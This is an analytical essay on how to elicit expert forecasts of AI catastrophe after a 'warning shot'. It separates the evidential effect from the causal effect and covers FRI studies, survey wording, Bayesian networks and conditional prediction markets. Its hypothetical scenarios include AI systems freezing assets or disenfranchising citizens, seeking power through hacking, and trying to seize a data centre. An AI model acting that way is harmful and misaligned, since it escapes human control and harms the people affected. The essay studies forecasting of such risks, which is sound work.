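Both calculations treat the whole gap as an effect of the policy, although some of it reflects what the policy's adoption reveals about the world. A world whose governments can agree on a pause and enforce it is probably better at handling AI in other ways. The bias could also run in the opposite direction because, as Rosenberg and colleagues note, governments might adopt regulations only because AI had become alarming. The medians come from different people, so the results are only approximate.

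Participants made forecasts on one event at a time, so they did not estimate how likely catastrophe would be after a warning shot if the policies followed, compared with if they didn't. In its summary of the project, the Forecasting Research Institute lists the links between such events as a question for future research, since many of them would tend to happen together.

### Administrative disempowerment

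The study that prompted Aldred's question, which FRI ran between May 2022 and October 2023, used a different kind of warning shot. McCaslin and colleagues interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about events that would change their minds, then turned the answers into 75 questions for eight superforecasters. Small groups of experts also answered some of the questions.

The warning shot, which the study calls administrative disempowerment, could take any of five forms by 2030. AI systems in some country would have to do one of the following:

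- freeze assets affecting at least 1% of the population or 0.5% of the economy for over a year;
- keep at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election;
- restrict the movement of more than 3% of residents for at least three months;
- limit internet access for more than 10% of the population for at least three months;
- legally bar more than 5% of citizens from certain housing or jobs for at least a year.

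Four of the five events have to last for months or longer. If AI froze people's savings but they noticed and restored them within a week, the event would not count. The duration requirement therefore selects cases in which the first response was slow or weak, as does the escalating question.

McCaslin and colleagues measured the change in people's estimates as a relative risk, which is the catastrophe estimate given the event divided by the estimate without that condition. It averaged 1.9 among the five experts who answered. The researchers drew the chart that Aldred saw by multiplying this average by 17%, the mean estimate of the whole expert group, which gives about 32%. Because that figure combines two averages, it may not match any expert's own estimate.

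A relative risk of 1.9 is high compared with the running example, where it is about 1.2 (21% divided by 18%). Even if nobody responded to the warning shot, the example's relative risk would be about 1.5 (35% divided by 23%). Reaching 1.9 without a response would require a likelihood ratio of about 9 instead of 3. The 1.9 could mean the five experts thought that this kind of event would reveal a great deal about alignment, or that the response would do harm.

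### Why the superforecasters' ratios are so large

Among the eight superforecasters, the average relative risk for the same event was 13, but one person's answer accounted for most of it. An average of ratios is very sensitive to a single extreme answer. If seven people had each given a relative risk of 2, the eighth would have had to give 90 to bring the average up to 13.

Such a large ratio is possible only for someone who starts with a very low estimate. For a forecaster who starts at 17%, a relative risk above 5.9 would take the estimate past 100%. A forecaster who starts at 0.1% can go to 1.3%, a relative risk of 13, and still think catastrophe very unlikely. That increase is only 1.2 percentage points, while the experts' relative risk of 1.9 added about 15 points to the figure in the chart.

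The same evidence also raises a low starting estimate by a larger proportion than a high one. Suppose two forecasters agree that a warning shot has a 60% chance of happening if alignment is hard and a 20% chance if it is easy, and that the response would cut the risk of catastrophe by 40%. Suppose also, for simplicity, that catastrophe happens only if alignment is hard. If the first forecaster starts with a 40% probability that alignment is hard, their catastrophe estimate is 1.6 times as high with a warning shot as without one. If the second starts at 1%, theirs is 3.5 times as high. The sceptics' larger relative increases in both FRI studies are therefore not evidence that they expected a worse response than the concerned participants did.

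### A warning shot with a failed response

In McCaslin and colleagues' comparison, the question that the superforecasters found most informative was whether AI would cause large-scale deaths and the response would be ineffectual. The average relative risk among the seven superforecasters who answered it was 23.

This question comes close to isolating the evidential effect. If the response is ineffectual, people can't expect it to lower the risk, so their estimates exclude most of the causal effect but still include the bad news. In the running example, this is like asking for the 35% estimate without a response instead of the 21% estimate with one.

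The difference between the 23 for mass deaths and the 13 for administrative disempowerment doesn't reliably measure the value of a good response, because the two questions describe different events. Mass deaths would be worse news about AI than frozen bank accounts, whatever people did afterwards. The question about deaths also ran to 2050 and the other only to 2030, and one extreme answer accounts for much of the 13.

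A failed response is also evidence about the difficulty of the problem, as well as about the government, since even a competent government may fail if the problem is too hard. Suppose that responses fail after 60% of the warning shots in hard worlds but only 30% of those in easy ones. In the running example, the response would then fail in 144 of the 240 hard worlds with a warning shot and 36 of the 120 easy ones. A forecaster who learned of the failure would raise the probability of "hard" from 66.7% to 80%, and the catastrophe estimate would be 41%. That is six percentage points higher than if the forecaster had simply imagined that nobody responded, because the failure is evidence that the problem is hard.

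A condition can also include a response that people did make. One of the ten-minute questions in the 2023 project asked about developers trying to disable or destroy an AI system that had cost at least $10 million, after it had sought power in some way. Hacking counted as seeking power, which makes this the question closest to the break-ins of 2026, though hacking alone would not have met the condition. The developers' response evidently did not reassure most participants about future systems. Nine of the 11 sceptics would have been more worried and none less. Of the five concerned participants who answered, three would have been more worried and one less.

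To separate what a warning shot reveals from what it changes, researchers would have to ask the same people about the same event with and without a response, and specify whether "without" means that nobody responded or that the response failed.

### FRI's reply to Aldred

When Aldred asked why the experts seemed so sure that a warning shot went with higher risk, FRI offered three considerations. First, only four to six experts had answered each question, too few to read much into any particular number. Second, the warning shot was an unusual one, administrative disempowerment, which the experts may have thought would provoke less of a reaction than deaths or damage, or be especially hard to recover from. Third, the concerned participants in the 2023 project, many of whom were also experts in the other study, had estimated a lower risk of catastrophe if escalating warning shots happened.

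The second consideration is plausible, given how long the restrictions had to last. The third is weaker than it looks because it relies on the hour-long answers. In the ten-minute rounds, the concerned group's estimates rose for both kinds of deadly or costly warning shot. McCaslin and colleagues list very quick forecasts as a limitation of their study, so the time people had may explain as much of the difference as the type of event. FRI acknowledged that the difference could also be due to chance, since the few people it randomly assigned to the question might have been unusually pessimistic about how society responds.

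FRI also hoped to learn more from versions of the question on Metaculus and Manifold, two public forecasting sites. More forecasters would make the average less dependent on any one forecaster, but they would still have to choose between the same two readings of the question.

### What samples this small can show

The seven concerned people who spent an hour on the escalating question gave answers from 6% to 90%. The median of 17% is one person's answer, so it can depend on who was in the group. If the seven were a random sample of similar experts, the true share who would lower their estimate could be anywhere from about 18% to 90%. The concerned group's seven-to-one split on a single warning shot is the most lopsided result on the two warning-shot questions, but if people were equally likely to go up or down, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 7% of the time.

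Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended many of the concerned participants, and the organisers chose people they expected to have high estimates. The samples were not random, so the concerned group's average cannot represent the views of AI researchers in general.

Even small groups can show that some well-informed forecasters would be less worried after a warning shot, so it would be wrong to say that experts agree on the direction. The written reasons are useful however few people gave them, because a reader can assess Riley's argument about slow regulation or Ume's about hidden abilities on its merits. The figures are far less useful for setting the size of either effect in a risk model. They also date from before the break-ins of 2026, which fell well short of the 10,000 deaths or $1 billion of damage that the questions about deadly or costly warning shots required.

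Most of the questions in the 2023 project will resolve in 2030, which will show who predicted the events better. The conditional forecasts will be much harder to check. If no such warning shot happens by then, nobody will find out what would have followed it. If one does, the forecasts about catastrophe still run to 2100.

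## Asking experts for each effect separately

The Forecasting Research Institute let participants choose between an all-things-considered and an all-else-equal forecast. A researcher could avoid that ambiguity by saying which forecast to give, asking for the parts of the forecast and calculating the whole from them, stating the response to the warning shot in the question, or describing unusual situations in which only one of the effects can occur. The sample questions all ask about catastrophe by 2100 and concern the same event, in which an AI system tries to take over a data centre before 2030 and fails.

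### Saying which forecast to give

A question that asks for an all-things-considered forecast might read:

> Suppose you learn that this event has happened. Taking into account everything you would learn about AI from it and everything people would do because of it, how likely is catastrophe?

One that asks for an all-else-equal forecast has to break the link with alignment difficulty:

> Suppose an outside group causes this event, and would have done so whether alignment was hard or easy. People react as they would to any such event. If your present view of how hard alignment is stays the same, how likely is catastrophe?

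The forecaster in the running example would answer 21% and 13.8%. To get the causal effect, the researcher also has to ask about an outside group that prevents all such events. The forecaster would answer 23%, which is 9.2 points higher than 13.8%. Using the overall estimate of about 18% instead of the 23% would understate the effect.

This method adds only a few words to a question, but it depends on people following the instruction. Tversky and Kahneman (1977), in *Causal Schemata in Judgments Under Uncertainty*, found that people tend to think about what an event will cause and forget what it reveals. In one problem, which closely resembles a warning shot, they asked whether fuel rationing in the 1990s was more likely if solar heating spread quickly in the 1980s or if it did not. Solar heating saves fuel, which makes rationing less likely. But people would mostly install it because fuel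 had become scarce and expensive, which is a sign that rationing is coming. Tversky and Kahneman thought this evidence of scarcity should outweigh the savings, yet 68 of 83 respondents said that rationing was less likely if solar heating spread.

Those respondents were not provably wrong, since no rule of probability settles which consideration is stronger. In another problem, 58 of 68 students said that Congress was more likely to pass a law against mercury pollution if more than 500 people died of mercury poisoning within five years, and also that this many deaths were less likely if Congress passed the law. As forecasts about the same five years, these answers contradict each other, because if the law is more probable given the deaths, the deaths must be more probable given the law. But the second answer is sensible if a student took the question to be about the law's effect. Some of the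 apparent errors may therefore come from the same ambiguity as in the question about warning shots.

AI forecasters do not seem to ignore the bad news to this extent, since most of the answers Rosenberg and colleagues collected went up. But those participants had spent weeks on the subject, and a quick survey might get answers more like the ones about solar heating.

People do better when they are shown the causal structure. Waldmann and Hagmayer (2005), in *Seeing Versus Doing*, told some of their 48 students that one substance in chimpanzees' blood raises the levels of two others. The warning-shot diagram has the same structure if the response is left out, with alignment difficulty as the first substance. The students saw data on 20 animals, then estimated how many of 20 new ones would have a high level of one effect, given a high level of the other. Their mean answer was 14.8 when a doctor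 had only observed the high level (the correct answer was 16) and 9.0 when the doctor had raised it by inoculation (the correct answer was 10).

The students were less accurate when the doctor had lowered the substance. The correct answer was still 10, but their mean answer was 6.3, close to halfway between 10 and the answer for a low level that the doctor had only observed. Waldmann and Hagmayer suspect that the students found it hard to imagine lowering a normal level. Experts may have similar trouble imagining an outside group that prevents all warning shots. If the absence of warning shots reassures them, they will answer below 23% and make the causal effect look too small.

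Small changes in wording can help people separate the two effects. In *Counterfactual Undoing in Deterministic Causal Reasoning*, Sloman and Lagnado (2002) told 78 students about rocketships in which component A causes component B to operate. Asked whether A would still operate if B "were not operating", 68% said yes. When the question said that B "were prevented from operating", 89% said yes. If B is not operating, that may be a sign that A has failed, but not if somebody has blocked B. A smaller comparison in the same paper found a difference in the same direction, but it was not statistically significant.

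Sloman and Lagnado also gave 238 students a set of abstract statements, either in causal form ("A causes B") or in if-then form. When asked whether A would have occurred if B had not, 79% of students given the causal form said yes, compared with 36% of those given the if-then form. A question that begins "If a warning shot happens" is therefore a poor way to ask for an all-else-equal forecast. The question should specify who causes the event and that their reasons have nothing to do with alignment.

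### Asking for the parts

A researcher can also leave the total alone and ask how likely alignment is to be hard, how likely a warning shot is at each level of difficulty, and how likely catastrophe is at each level with and without a response. These seven answers are enough to compute every figure in the running example, so they isolate both effects. One of the questions might read:

> Suppose alignment is easy. How likely is this event before 2030, counting every way it could come about, including human error?

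The reminder about human error matters because experts may otherwise leave it out of their answers. *Neglect of Alternative Causes in Predictive but Not Diagnostic Reasoning* reports three studies, one with medical professionals and two with undergraduates. As its title indicates, people overlooked other possible causes when they reasoned from cause to effect, but not when they reasoned from effect to cause. In the running example, human error adds 15 percentage points to the chance of a warning shot at both levels of difficulty. An expert who forgot this would answer 45% and 5% instead of 60% and 20%, which would raise the computed estimate after a warning shot from 21% to 26%.

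People make a different mistake when asked in the other direction, for the probability that alignment is hard given a warning shot. In a problem of Tversky and Kahneman's, 85% of a city's cabs are Green and 15% are Blue, and a witness who is right 80% of the time says that the cab in an accident was Blue. The correct probability that it was Blue is 41%, but the median answer was 80%, which ignores how rare Blue cabs are.

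If the forecaster in the running example ignored the starting probability, it would do little harm, since a likelihood ratio of 3 would give them 75% instead of the correct 66.7%. But a sceptic who starts with a 1% probability that alignment is hard should move to about 3%, and the same mistake would also take them to 75%. It is safer to ask experts how likely the effect is given the cause, remind them of the other possible causes, and use a spreadsheet to calculate the probability of the cause given the effect.

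Recent news could also distort the answers. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) warns that experts may give too much weight to a recent, high-profile failure. After the break-ins of 2026, an expert might put the chance of a warning shot at 90% in hard worlds and 30% in easy ones, when 60% and 20% would be more reasonable. Both pairs give a likelihood ratio of 3, so the estimate after a warning shot is still 21%. Exaggeration distorts this estimate only if it is proportionally larger for one kind of world than for the other.

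The weakest part of this method is the word "hard". Nobody will observe whether alignment was hard, so nobody can score the answers, and two experts may define the word differently. Hard worlds also vary in difficulty. If warning shots are more common in the nearly hopeless ones than in the merely difficult ones, some of the bad news a shot reveals will be mistaken for an effect of the response. Using three or four levels of difficulty would reduce this problem but require more questions.

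### Fixing the response

Another approach is to ask about the same event twice, with different responses:

> This event happens. Within two years, the United States and China both require licences and outside audits for the most advanced AI, and enforce them. How likely is catastrophe?

> This event happens. Within two years, neither country has changed its laws, and AI companies carry on as before. How likely is catastrophe?

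FRI asked about mass deaths with an ineffectual response, but not about mass deaths with an effective one. Questions like these should describe what people do, not how well it works, because if "an effective response" means one that prevents catastrophe, the probability of catastrophe after it is zero by definition.

A response is also evidence about how hard the world is, so the difference between the two answers doesn't measure the effect of the response alone. Suppose, as before, that strict laws follow half of the warning shots in hard worlds and a quarter of those in easy ones, and that the laws cut the risk by 40% while doing nothing leaves it unchanged. The forecaster would answer 24.6% with the laws and 30.7% without them. The gap is about 6 points, but the laws actually lower this forecaster's risk by 14 points, from 35% to 21%.

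The error can also go the other way. In the earlier example, where responses fail more often in hard worlds, the estimate was 41% after a failure and would be 17.4% after a success, a gap of almost 24 points.

The remedy is to give the response a cause unrelated to AI. In one version of the question, the bill passes by one vote because an opponent is ill, and in the other it fails by one vote because a supporter is ill. The forecaster learns the same things about alignment from both versions, and puts the chance of catastrophe at 21% if the bill passes and 35% if it fails. The difference is an estimate only of what the bill would do if it passed, so a forecast also needs the probability that it will pass.

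Safety cases, structured arguments that an AI system is safe enough to use, also need this sort of probability. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) gives the example of a claim that a company will take a system offline within a day of discovering that it is unsafe. An assessor has to predict whether executives would bear the cost. The paper proposes the Delphi method, in which experts answer separately, see one another's answers and reasons, then answer again.

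### Secret incidents and false alarms

If nobody else knows about an event, nobody can respond to it. A question about a secret incident therefore isolates the evidence:

> You alone discover that this event took place last year. Nobody else will ever find out, and you cannot act on it. How likely is catastrophe?

A false alarm has the opposite property:

> Everyone else comes to believe that this event happened and responds accordingly. Only you know that the story was a mistake that had nothing to do with how AI systems behave. How likely is catastrophe?

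In the running example, the expert answers 35% to the secret-incident question and 16.25% to the matching question, in which the forecaster alone learns that no such event took place. The difference of 18.75 points is the evidential term. The expert answers 13.8% to the false-alarm question and 23% when there is no alarm of any kind, so the false alarm multiplies the risk by 0.6. Multiplying 35% by 0.6 gives 21%, which matches the all-things-considered forecast. An expert whose answers fail this check may simply believe that the response helps more in one kind of world than in another.

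Both stories work less well as the event gets bigger. The OpenAI employee who knew of internal incidents before July 2026 was nearly in the position of the lone discoverer, but nobody can keep an attack that kills thousands a secret. Keeping a secret is also evidence about whoever kept it, and forecasters may find it hard to believe that the discoverer would stay quiet. The false alarm leaves out the effects of real damage, such as an economy too weakened to pay for safety research. An expert may also assume that the truth would come out, and answer as if the hoax had been discredited.

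### A questionnaire

The order of the questions can affect the answers. Strueder, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Eliciting Risk Perceptions*, told 750 Americans about an unfamiliar fungal disease and asked them to estimate their risk and decide whether to get vaccinated. Two groups estimated their risk "if not vaccinated", one of them after making the decision. A third group estimated it before hearing that there was a vaccine. Perceived risk was more strongly linked to the decision in the group that decided first than in the third group, perhaps because people adjusted their estimates to fit their choice. The bias was small, and the researchers still recommend conditional wording. For warning shots, it would be wise to ask for forecasts before opinions on policy.

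*Improving Precautionary Communication in the EMF Field*, a study of how people see the risks of mobile phones, offers a model for laying out the questions. Participants answered the general question first, on a separate page, because it seems incomplete to people who have already seen the more specific ones. They then answered the questions about risk with and without precautions together, after a note saying that some people would give the same answer to both and others would not.

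A short questionnaire on this pattern would first define "hard", for example to mean that the alignment methods in use in 2026 would fail on AI that outperforms people at most work. It would put questions 1 and 2 on one page and the others on the next.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| 1. How likely is catastrophe? | 18% |
| 2. Suppose you learn that a warning shot has happened before 2030. Taking everything into account, how likely is catastrophe? | 30% |
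| 3. Picture 100 worlds that fit what you know today. In how many is alignment hard? | 40 |
| 4. Picture 100 worlds where alignment is hard. In how many does a warning shot happen before 2030, from any cause? | 60 |
| 5. And in 100 worlds where it is easy? | 20 |
| 6. Picture 100 hard worlds where nobody responds to a warning shot, because there was none or because people ignored it. How many end in catastrophe? | 50 |
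| 7. And of 100 such easy worlds? | 5 |
| 8. Picture 100 hard worlds where a warning shot happens and people respond as you would expect. How many end in catastrophe? | 30 |
| 9. And of 100 such easy worlds? | 3 |

Answers 3 to 9 come from the running example and give a 21% chance of catastrophe after a warning shot. Answer 2 is an invented direct estimate of that chance, and its 30% differs from the 21%.

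The later questions ask about numbers of worlds because people handle counts better than percentages. *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise* describes a training study by Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer in which hardly anyone could solve Bayesian problems at the start. After training, people taught to put probabilities into Bayes' rule got about 60% right, while those taught to draw grids or trees of cases got 75–90%. Five weeks later, the people taught the rule had dropped to about 20% unless they had been promised a reward, while the others had kept most of their skill. Even if a spreadsheet does the calculation, an expert who can follow it is better able to object to the result.

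### When the direct answer disagrees

A researcher should not simply average the 21% and the 30%, because the expert may be able to identify the cause of the gap. Sometimes the direct answer itself suggests the cause. The expert would answer near 14% if they had kept their original view of alignment, and so had made an all-else-equal forecast. An answer near 35% suggests that they left out the response.

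For an answer of 30%, the researcher can work out how far each part would have to move to produce it:

- The response would have to cut the risk by about 14% instead of 40%.
- Or the risk in hard worlds without a response would have to be 72.5% instead of 50%.
- Or the warning shot would have to make the expert certain that alignment is hard.

The researcher can then show these to the expert. Few people would accept the third, so the expert probably either expects less from the response than answers 8 and 9 imply or thinks hard worlds are more dangerous than answer 6 implies. Perhaps they wrote down the response they hoped for. If so, they should revise those answers, and the computed figure will move towards the direct one.

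The expert may also stand by all the separate estimates and say that a warning shot would mean powerful AI was coming sooner. The direct answer then includes an effect that the diagram leaves out, and the researcher should add timelines to the diagram. Or the expert may look at the sum and decide that 30% was a bad guess. If the two figures still differ, publishing both is more honest than choosing one.

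The computed figure is not necessarily the better one. It would be 24.6% if answer 5 were 10 instead of 20, and 18.4% if answer 5 were 30, and few experts could say with confidence which of these three values for answer 5 is right. Korb, Nyberg and colleagues (2020), in *Individuals vs. BARD*, compare software for this kind of calculation to a pocket calculator, which combines numbers accurately whether or not they are right.

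People who answer question 2 first may also choose their later answers to match, so half of the experts could answer the parts first. If the gap is much smaller in one half than in the other, the order has affected the answers.

### Whether experts can build the diagram

A causal diagram with a table of probabilities for each part is called a causal Bayesian network. Laypeople can learn to use one in a day. In *Widening Access to Bayesian Problem Solving*, Cruz, Connor Desai and colleagues (2020) gave 59 people three difficult problems, with two and a half hours for each. One group of 29 built networks with a program called BARD, after up to three and a half hours of training. The other 30 people had an hour and a half of general training in probability and a blank document. On the questions that asked for probabilities, the BARD group earned 48% of the marks and the other group 20%. The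 BARD group still missed about half the marks, and some of its advantage could be due to the longer training.

Korb and colleagues then tested BARD with 256 participants, comparing 25 teams that used it with 58 individuals who had ordinary office software. On each problem, the teams' average score exceeded the individuals' by 1.4 to 2.2 standard deviations of the individuals' scores. This is a very large gain, but an unknown part of it comes from teamwork. The problems also supplied the probabilities, so both experiments show that networks help people combine probabilities, but not that people can estimate them well for an event that has never happened.

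Experts in other fields have drawn much larger diagrams than the one for warning shots. Mascaro, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Modeling COVID-19 disease processes by remote elicitation of causal Bayesian networks*, spent 126 hours in online meetings with 35 medical experts, mapping how the disease moves through the body. The experts agreed on most of what was known, except about the immune system. They had no training in Bayesian networks, so a modelling specialist led the discussions. The team concentrated on the diagram's arrows and planned to take the probabilities from patient data later. Researchers who study AI catastrophe have no such data.

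Agreeing on the diagram's arrows first would still be worth the time. *Customised Structural Elicitation* (2018) recommends settling the structure in everyday language before asking for probabilities, and warns that Bayesian networks often do not match the way experts describe a problem. An AI expert might think of a series of warning shots, each of which changes how people react to the next, and the four-part diagram cannot show that. It would also help to ask early whether anything besides alignment difficulty makes both warning shots and catastrophe more likely.

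Whoever consults the experts should record how the group reached agreement. *Reporting Standards for Bayesian Network Modelling* found that the structure came from experts in about two thirds of the published networks it reviewed. Only about a third of those networks came with a good, detailed description of the process, and only half of all the networks were explicitly labelled as causal or non-causal.

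### What the extra questions cost

Asking for the parts is the only one of the four methods that researchers have tested at length on an AI question, and that question was not about warning shots. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), nine cybersecurity experts estimated how AI would change the parts of an attack, over two rounds of a Delphi process. One ransomware model had ten parts and five levels of AI ability, so each expert had to give 50 best guesses, with a range and a reason for each. The process takes weeks or months. FRI's question about mass deaths partly tested fixing the response. Stating the reading and using secret incidents or false alarms are still only proposals for AI warning shots, although the experiments with chimpanzees and rocketships tested the skill they require.

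Seven questions about one event are manageable. Answers 3, 6 and 7 stay the same from one event to another, so ten warning shots would take 43 questions, compared with ten if the researcher asked only for direct answers. At ten minutes each, the 43 questions would take about seven hours. Participants in Rosenberg and colleagues' project could have found the time, but few would for an ordinary survey.

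Each two-level factor added to the diagram doubles the number of questions. Two levels of difficulty, with and without a response, make four questions about risk. Adding short and long timelines makes eight, and another two-level factor makes 16. *Approaches for Reducing Expert Burden in Bayesian Network Parameterization* (Blomaard, Nane and Hanea, 2025) describes a network about bees for which ten experts supplied 32 values each, after the researchers had simplified the network so that the experts could finish in time.

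Blomaard and colleagues tested shortcuts, including InterBeta, in which experts describe only the best and worst combinations of factors and a formula fills in the rest. For warning shots, the experts would consider a world where alignment is easy and the response is good, and one where alignment is hard and there is no response. But the formula assumes that each factor always pushes in the same direction. It could not represent a hasty response that helps if alignment is hard but does harm if it is easy, a possibility researchers would want to find out about.

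Language models could take the experts' place, which would make it practical to ask hundreds of questions. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) tries this for AI-assisted cyberattacks and checks the models' estimates against published benchmarks and two studies of human experts. But catastrophe estimates have no benchmark to check against, and the human studies differ on the direction of the effect.

A survey with room for only one more question could follow the all-things-considered forecast with a forecast that assumes nobody responds to the warning shot. The question could explain that the news breaks in the last week of an election and people never return to it. A forecaster who answers 21% and then 35% expects the response to remove 40% of the risk, while one who answers 21% both times expects it to make no difference.

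## Whether conditional prediction markets can isolate the causal effect

In a prediction market, people bet on future events, and the price of a bet estimates the event's probability. A conditional prediction market cancels every bet unless some other event happens first. Traders lose money if they estimate badly, unlike people answering a survey. But the price estimates the probability of catastrophe given a warning shot, P(C|W), which mixes what the warning shot reveals about the risk with how it changes the risk. The market can isolate a causal effect if someone controls whether the condition happens, but nobody controls whether a warning shot happens.

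### How the refund works

The pseudonymous blogger Dynomight, in *Prediction market does not imply causation* (2022), explains conditional prediction markets using the example of a treaty to cut carbon dioxide emissions. One trader stakes $9 that emissions will go up over the next ten years, and another stakes $1 that they will go down. If the treaty becomes law, the winner takes both stakes. If it doesn't, both traders get their money back. If the market settles at these odds, traders think there is a 90% chance that emissions will rise given the treaty. A second market, which refunds the bets if the treaty becomes law, gives the probability without it.

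A similar contract on warning shots could pay $1 if catastrophe follows a warning shot and refund the buyer if no warning shot happens. (Whether anyone could collect the $1 is a separate problem, discussed below.) Because of the refund, worlds without a warning shot don't affect the buyer's break-even price, which is 21 cents in the running example.

A trader who counted only the causal effect would value the contract at 13.8 cents and sell it for 15, and would then lose an average of six cents each time a warning shot happened. The payment rule therefore rewards an all-things-considered forecast. This removes the ambiguity in the Forecasting Research Institute's questions, but it makes the market price the wrong number for anyone who wants the causal effect.

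### An election and a nuclear attack

In *Prediction Markets are Confounded* (2015), Anders_H shows how such prices can mislead voters even when every trader is well informed. The example imagines a US election between Hillary Clinton and Jeb Bush. North Korea's leader, Kim Jong-un, hates Clinton and talks of a nuclear attack, so voters set up a market to find out whether electing her would make one more likely. Meanwhile, a more peaceful rival may overthrow Kim. There are seven equally likely ways for events to turn out:

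| Kim Jong-un | Election winner | Number of cases | Cases with a nuclear attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays in power | Clinton | 2 | 1 |
| Stays in power | Bush | 2 | 1 |
| Overthrown | Clinton | 1 | 0 |
| Overthrown | Bush | 2 | 0 |

Clinton wins in three cases and an attack follows in one of them, so the market price implies a risk of one in three if she wins, compared with one in four if Bush wins. Voters who trust these prices will elect Bush. But by assumption, the choice of president makes no difference in any of the seven cases. If voters could force either result, the risk would be two in seven either way. Clinton's victory is associated with a higher risk only because she is more likely to win if Kim stays in power.

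Traders could correct for this with a separate market for each of Kim's possible fates. Whoever wins, the risk is one half if he stays and zero if he falls. Weighting these risks by the chance of each fate again gives two in seven. Anders_H thinks this is impractical because each extra confounder multiplies the number of markets, and people may disagree about what the confounders are. It would be impossible for warning shots because the organiser could never establish whether alignment had been hard or easy, and so could not pay the winners.

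### Choosing policies by their prices

The economist Robin Hanson proposed in 1999 that conditional markets could guide decisions, and he later called their use in government futarchy. As *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate* explains, citizens would decide democratically what they want, traders would bet on which policies would achieve it, and the government would adopt the policies with the best prices. (Bets on Manifold mostly use play money.)

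In June 2025, Dynomight argued in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* that conditional prediction markets can't isolate causal effects, because their prices are conditional probabilities and a government needs to know what its decision would cause. Suppose Tesla's board wants to know whether firing Elon Musk would raise the share price. Traders think a new chief executive would do slightly better, but they have also heard a rumour that the board's chair hates Musk and might wreck the company to hurt him. If the chair fires Musk, the rumour is probably true, so traders expect a low share price after a firing even though they think the firing itself would help.

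Dynomight argues that the problem would remain even if the board promised to act on the prices, and illustrates this with a bet on two coins. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of always landing tails. When betting ends, the organiser flips the coin with the higher price, pays $1 for heads and refunds all bets on the other coin. If traders discover before betting ends that coin B always lands tails, its price will collapse and its buyers will get their money back. If they discover that it always lands heads, its buyers will win. Coin B is therefore the better bet, although coin A is more likely to land heads.

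Bolton Bailey, a Manifold user, ran this test and revealed what kind of coin B was a day before betting closed. Before the reveal, traders bid coin B up to about 90%. The Manifold newsletter accepted the result but compared the problem to gerrymandering, which is a real fault that careful design can limit. It also argued that real decisions rarely involve such exact odds or such a well-timed reveal.

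Dynomight also proved that no change to the payouts can solve the problem as long as options with low prices always end in refunds. Two traders might agree about everything that would happen if a coin's price ended high enough for a flip, but disagree about how the coin would land if its price ended too low. That disagreement can't affect their winnings, so both will pay the same price.

### Hanson's reply

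In *Decision Conditional Prices Reflect Causal Chances*, Hanson argues that a market price reflects more than statistical correlation, because traders use what they know about causes. If they know everything the decision-maker knows, they learn nothing new from the decision, and the price is the number the decision-maker needs. This is right when that condition holds. For example, traders who already knew the Tesla chair's intentions would learn nothing about them from a firing.

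The trouble arises when the decision-maker knows more than the traders. In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson traces it to cases where traders set a price, new information comes out, and the decision-maker then acts on that information. He calls the resulting error decision selection bias. He proposes letting people with inside information trade and announcing the decision just before making it, so that no new information can arrive in between.

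In Bailey's test, the bias had disappeared by the time betting closed because everyone then knew which kind of coin B was. But Dynomight described a harder version, in which each day brings a 1-in-30 chance that the organiser closes the market and an equal chance that the organiser reveals which kind of coin B is. Imagine 100 such markets in which coin B has the higher price. In 50 of them, the market closes first, the organiser flips coin B, and it lands heads in 29.5 on average. In the other 50, the organiser reveals the coin first. Coin B turns out to be the heads coin in 29.5 of these, and buyers get refunds in the other 20.5. Bets on coin B therefore count in 79.5 markets and win in 59, so the fair price is about 74 cents instead of 59.

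This distortion can give a worse option the highest price. A commenter on Dynomight's essay defended futarchy by arguing that the distortion matters only for options unlikely to win, and that the best option still gets the highest price even though individual prices may be wrong. The harder version of the coin test is a counterexample. If coin B had a 50% chance of being the heads coin, the same calculation would price it at about 67 cents, still above coin A's 60. Whenever the market closed before the reveal, the organiser would flip coin B, even though its chance of landing heads was ten percentage points lower.

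Hanson agrees that prices are badly biased in both versions. He proposes holding a fresh market before each moment when a decision is possible, with "wait" as a third option. That would work for the coins, because nothing could happen between the price and the decision. Dynomight is therefore right about what the prices mean by default, although careful timing can sometimes change it, as Hanson argues. They disagree about how often the problem would arise in practice. Hanson argues in *Decision Selection Bias* that it is rare, but he bases this on diagrams of a company's possible share prices, not on a record of real decisions.

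### Leaving some decisions to chance

Another way to get a causal price is to make the decision at random. A government would not want to make all its decisions that way, so Dynomight suggests rolling a 20-sided die. If the roll is 1 to 19, all bets are cancelled and the decision-maker chooses freely, using the prices as a guide. If it is 20, the bets count and a coin flip makes the decision. Traders can win or lose money only when a coin has decided, so the decision is not evidence about anything else. This also avoids the impossibility proof, since a low price for an option no longer leads the organiser to refund every bet on it.

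Hanson suggests that a government randomly reject about 5% of the proposals it would otherwise adopt. He thinks this would give good estimates of what happens without a proposal. A reader objected that the bets would also have to be conditional on the rejection being random, which seems correct. If the government likes half of 100 proposals, it rejects 50 on purpose and only two or three by chance, so a price that covers all these rejections will mostly reflect the deliberate ones.

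*No, Futarchy Doesn't Have This EDT Flaw* argues that 0.1% of decisions would be enough. (EDT is evidential decision theory, which recommends the action that would be the best news.) Since traders would get their money back 99.9% of the time, the organiser would have to offer a thousand times the usual subsidy to interest them, for instance $10 million instead of $10,000. By the essay's estimate, an insurer would cover this for about $10,010, because the organiser would so rarely have to pay.

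Readers pointed out that traders also have to tie up their own money, which could be earning interest elsewhere. One suggested running 1,000 markets together and letting only one count, so that traders could use the same money in all of them. Another worried that a company that would gain $1 million from a decision could manipulate it by betting $100 million at a bad price, because the company would lose that money only one time in a thousand. The essay's author replied that other traders could bet just as much against the company. That is true on average, but they would need to have $100 million available for a bet that almost never counts.

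### What this means for warning shots

None of these remedies separates what a warning shot reveals from what it changes. Hanson's remedy is to share what the decision-maker knows, but nobody decides whether a warning shot happens. Randomisation has the same limit. A comment on the 0.1% proposal gives the example of someone who fears that Apple will sue them and wants to know what would follow, but cannot make Apple decide at random whether to sue.

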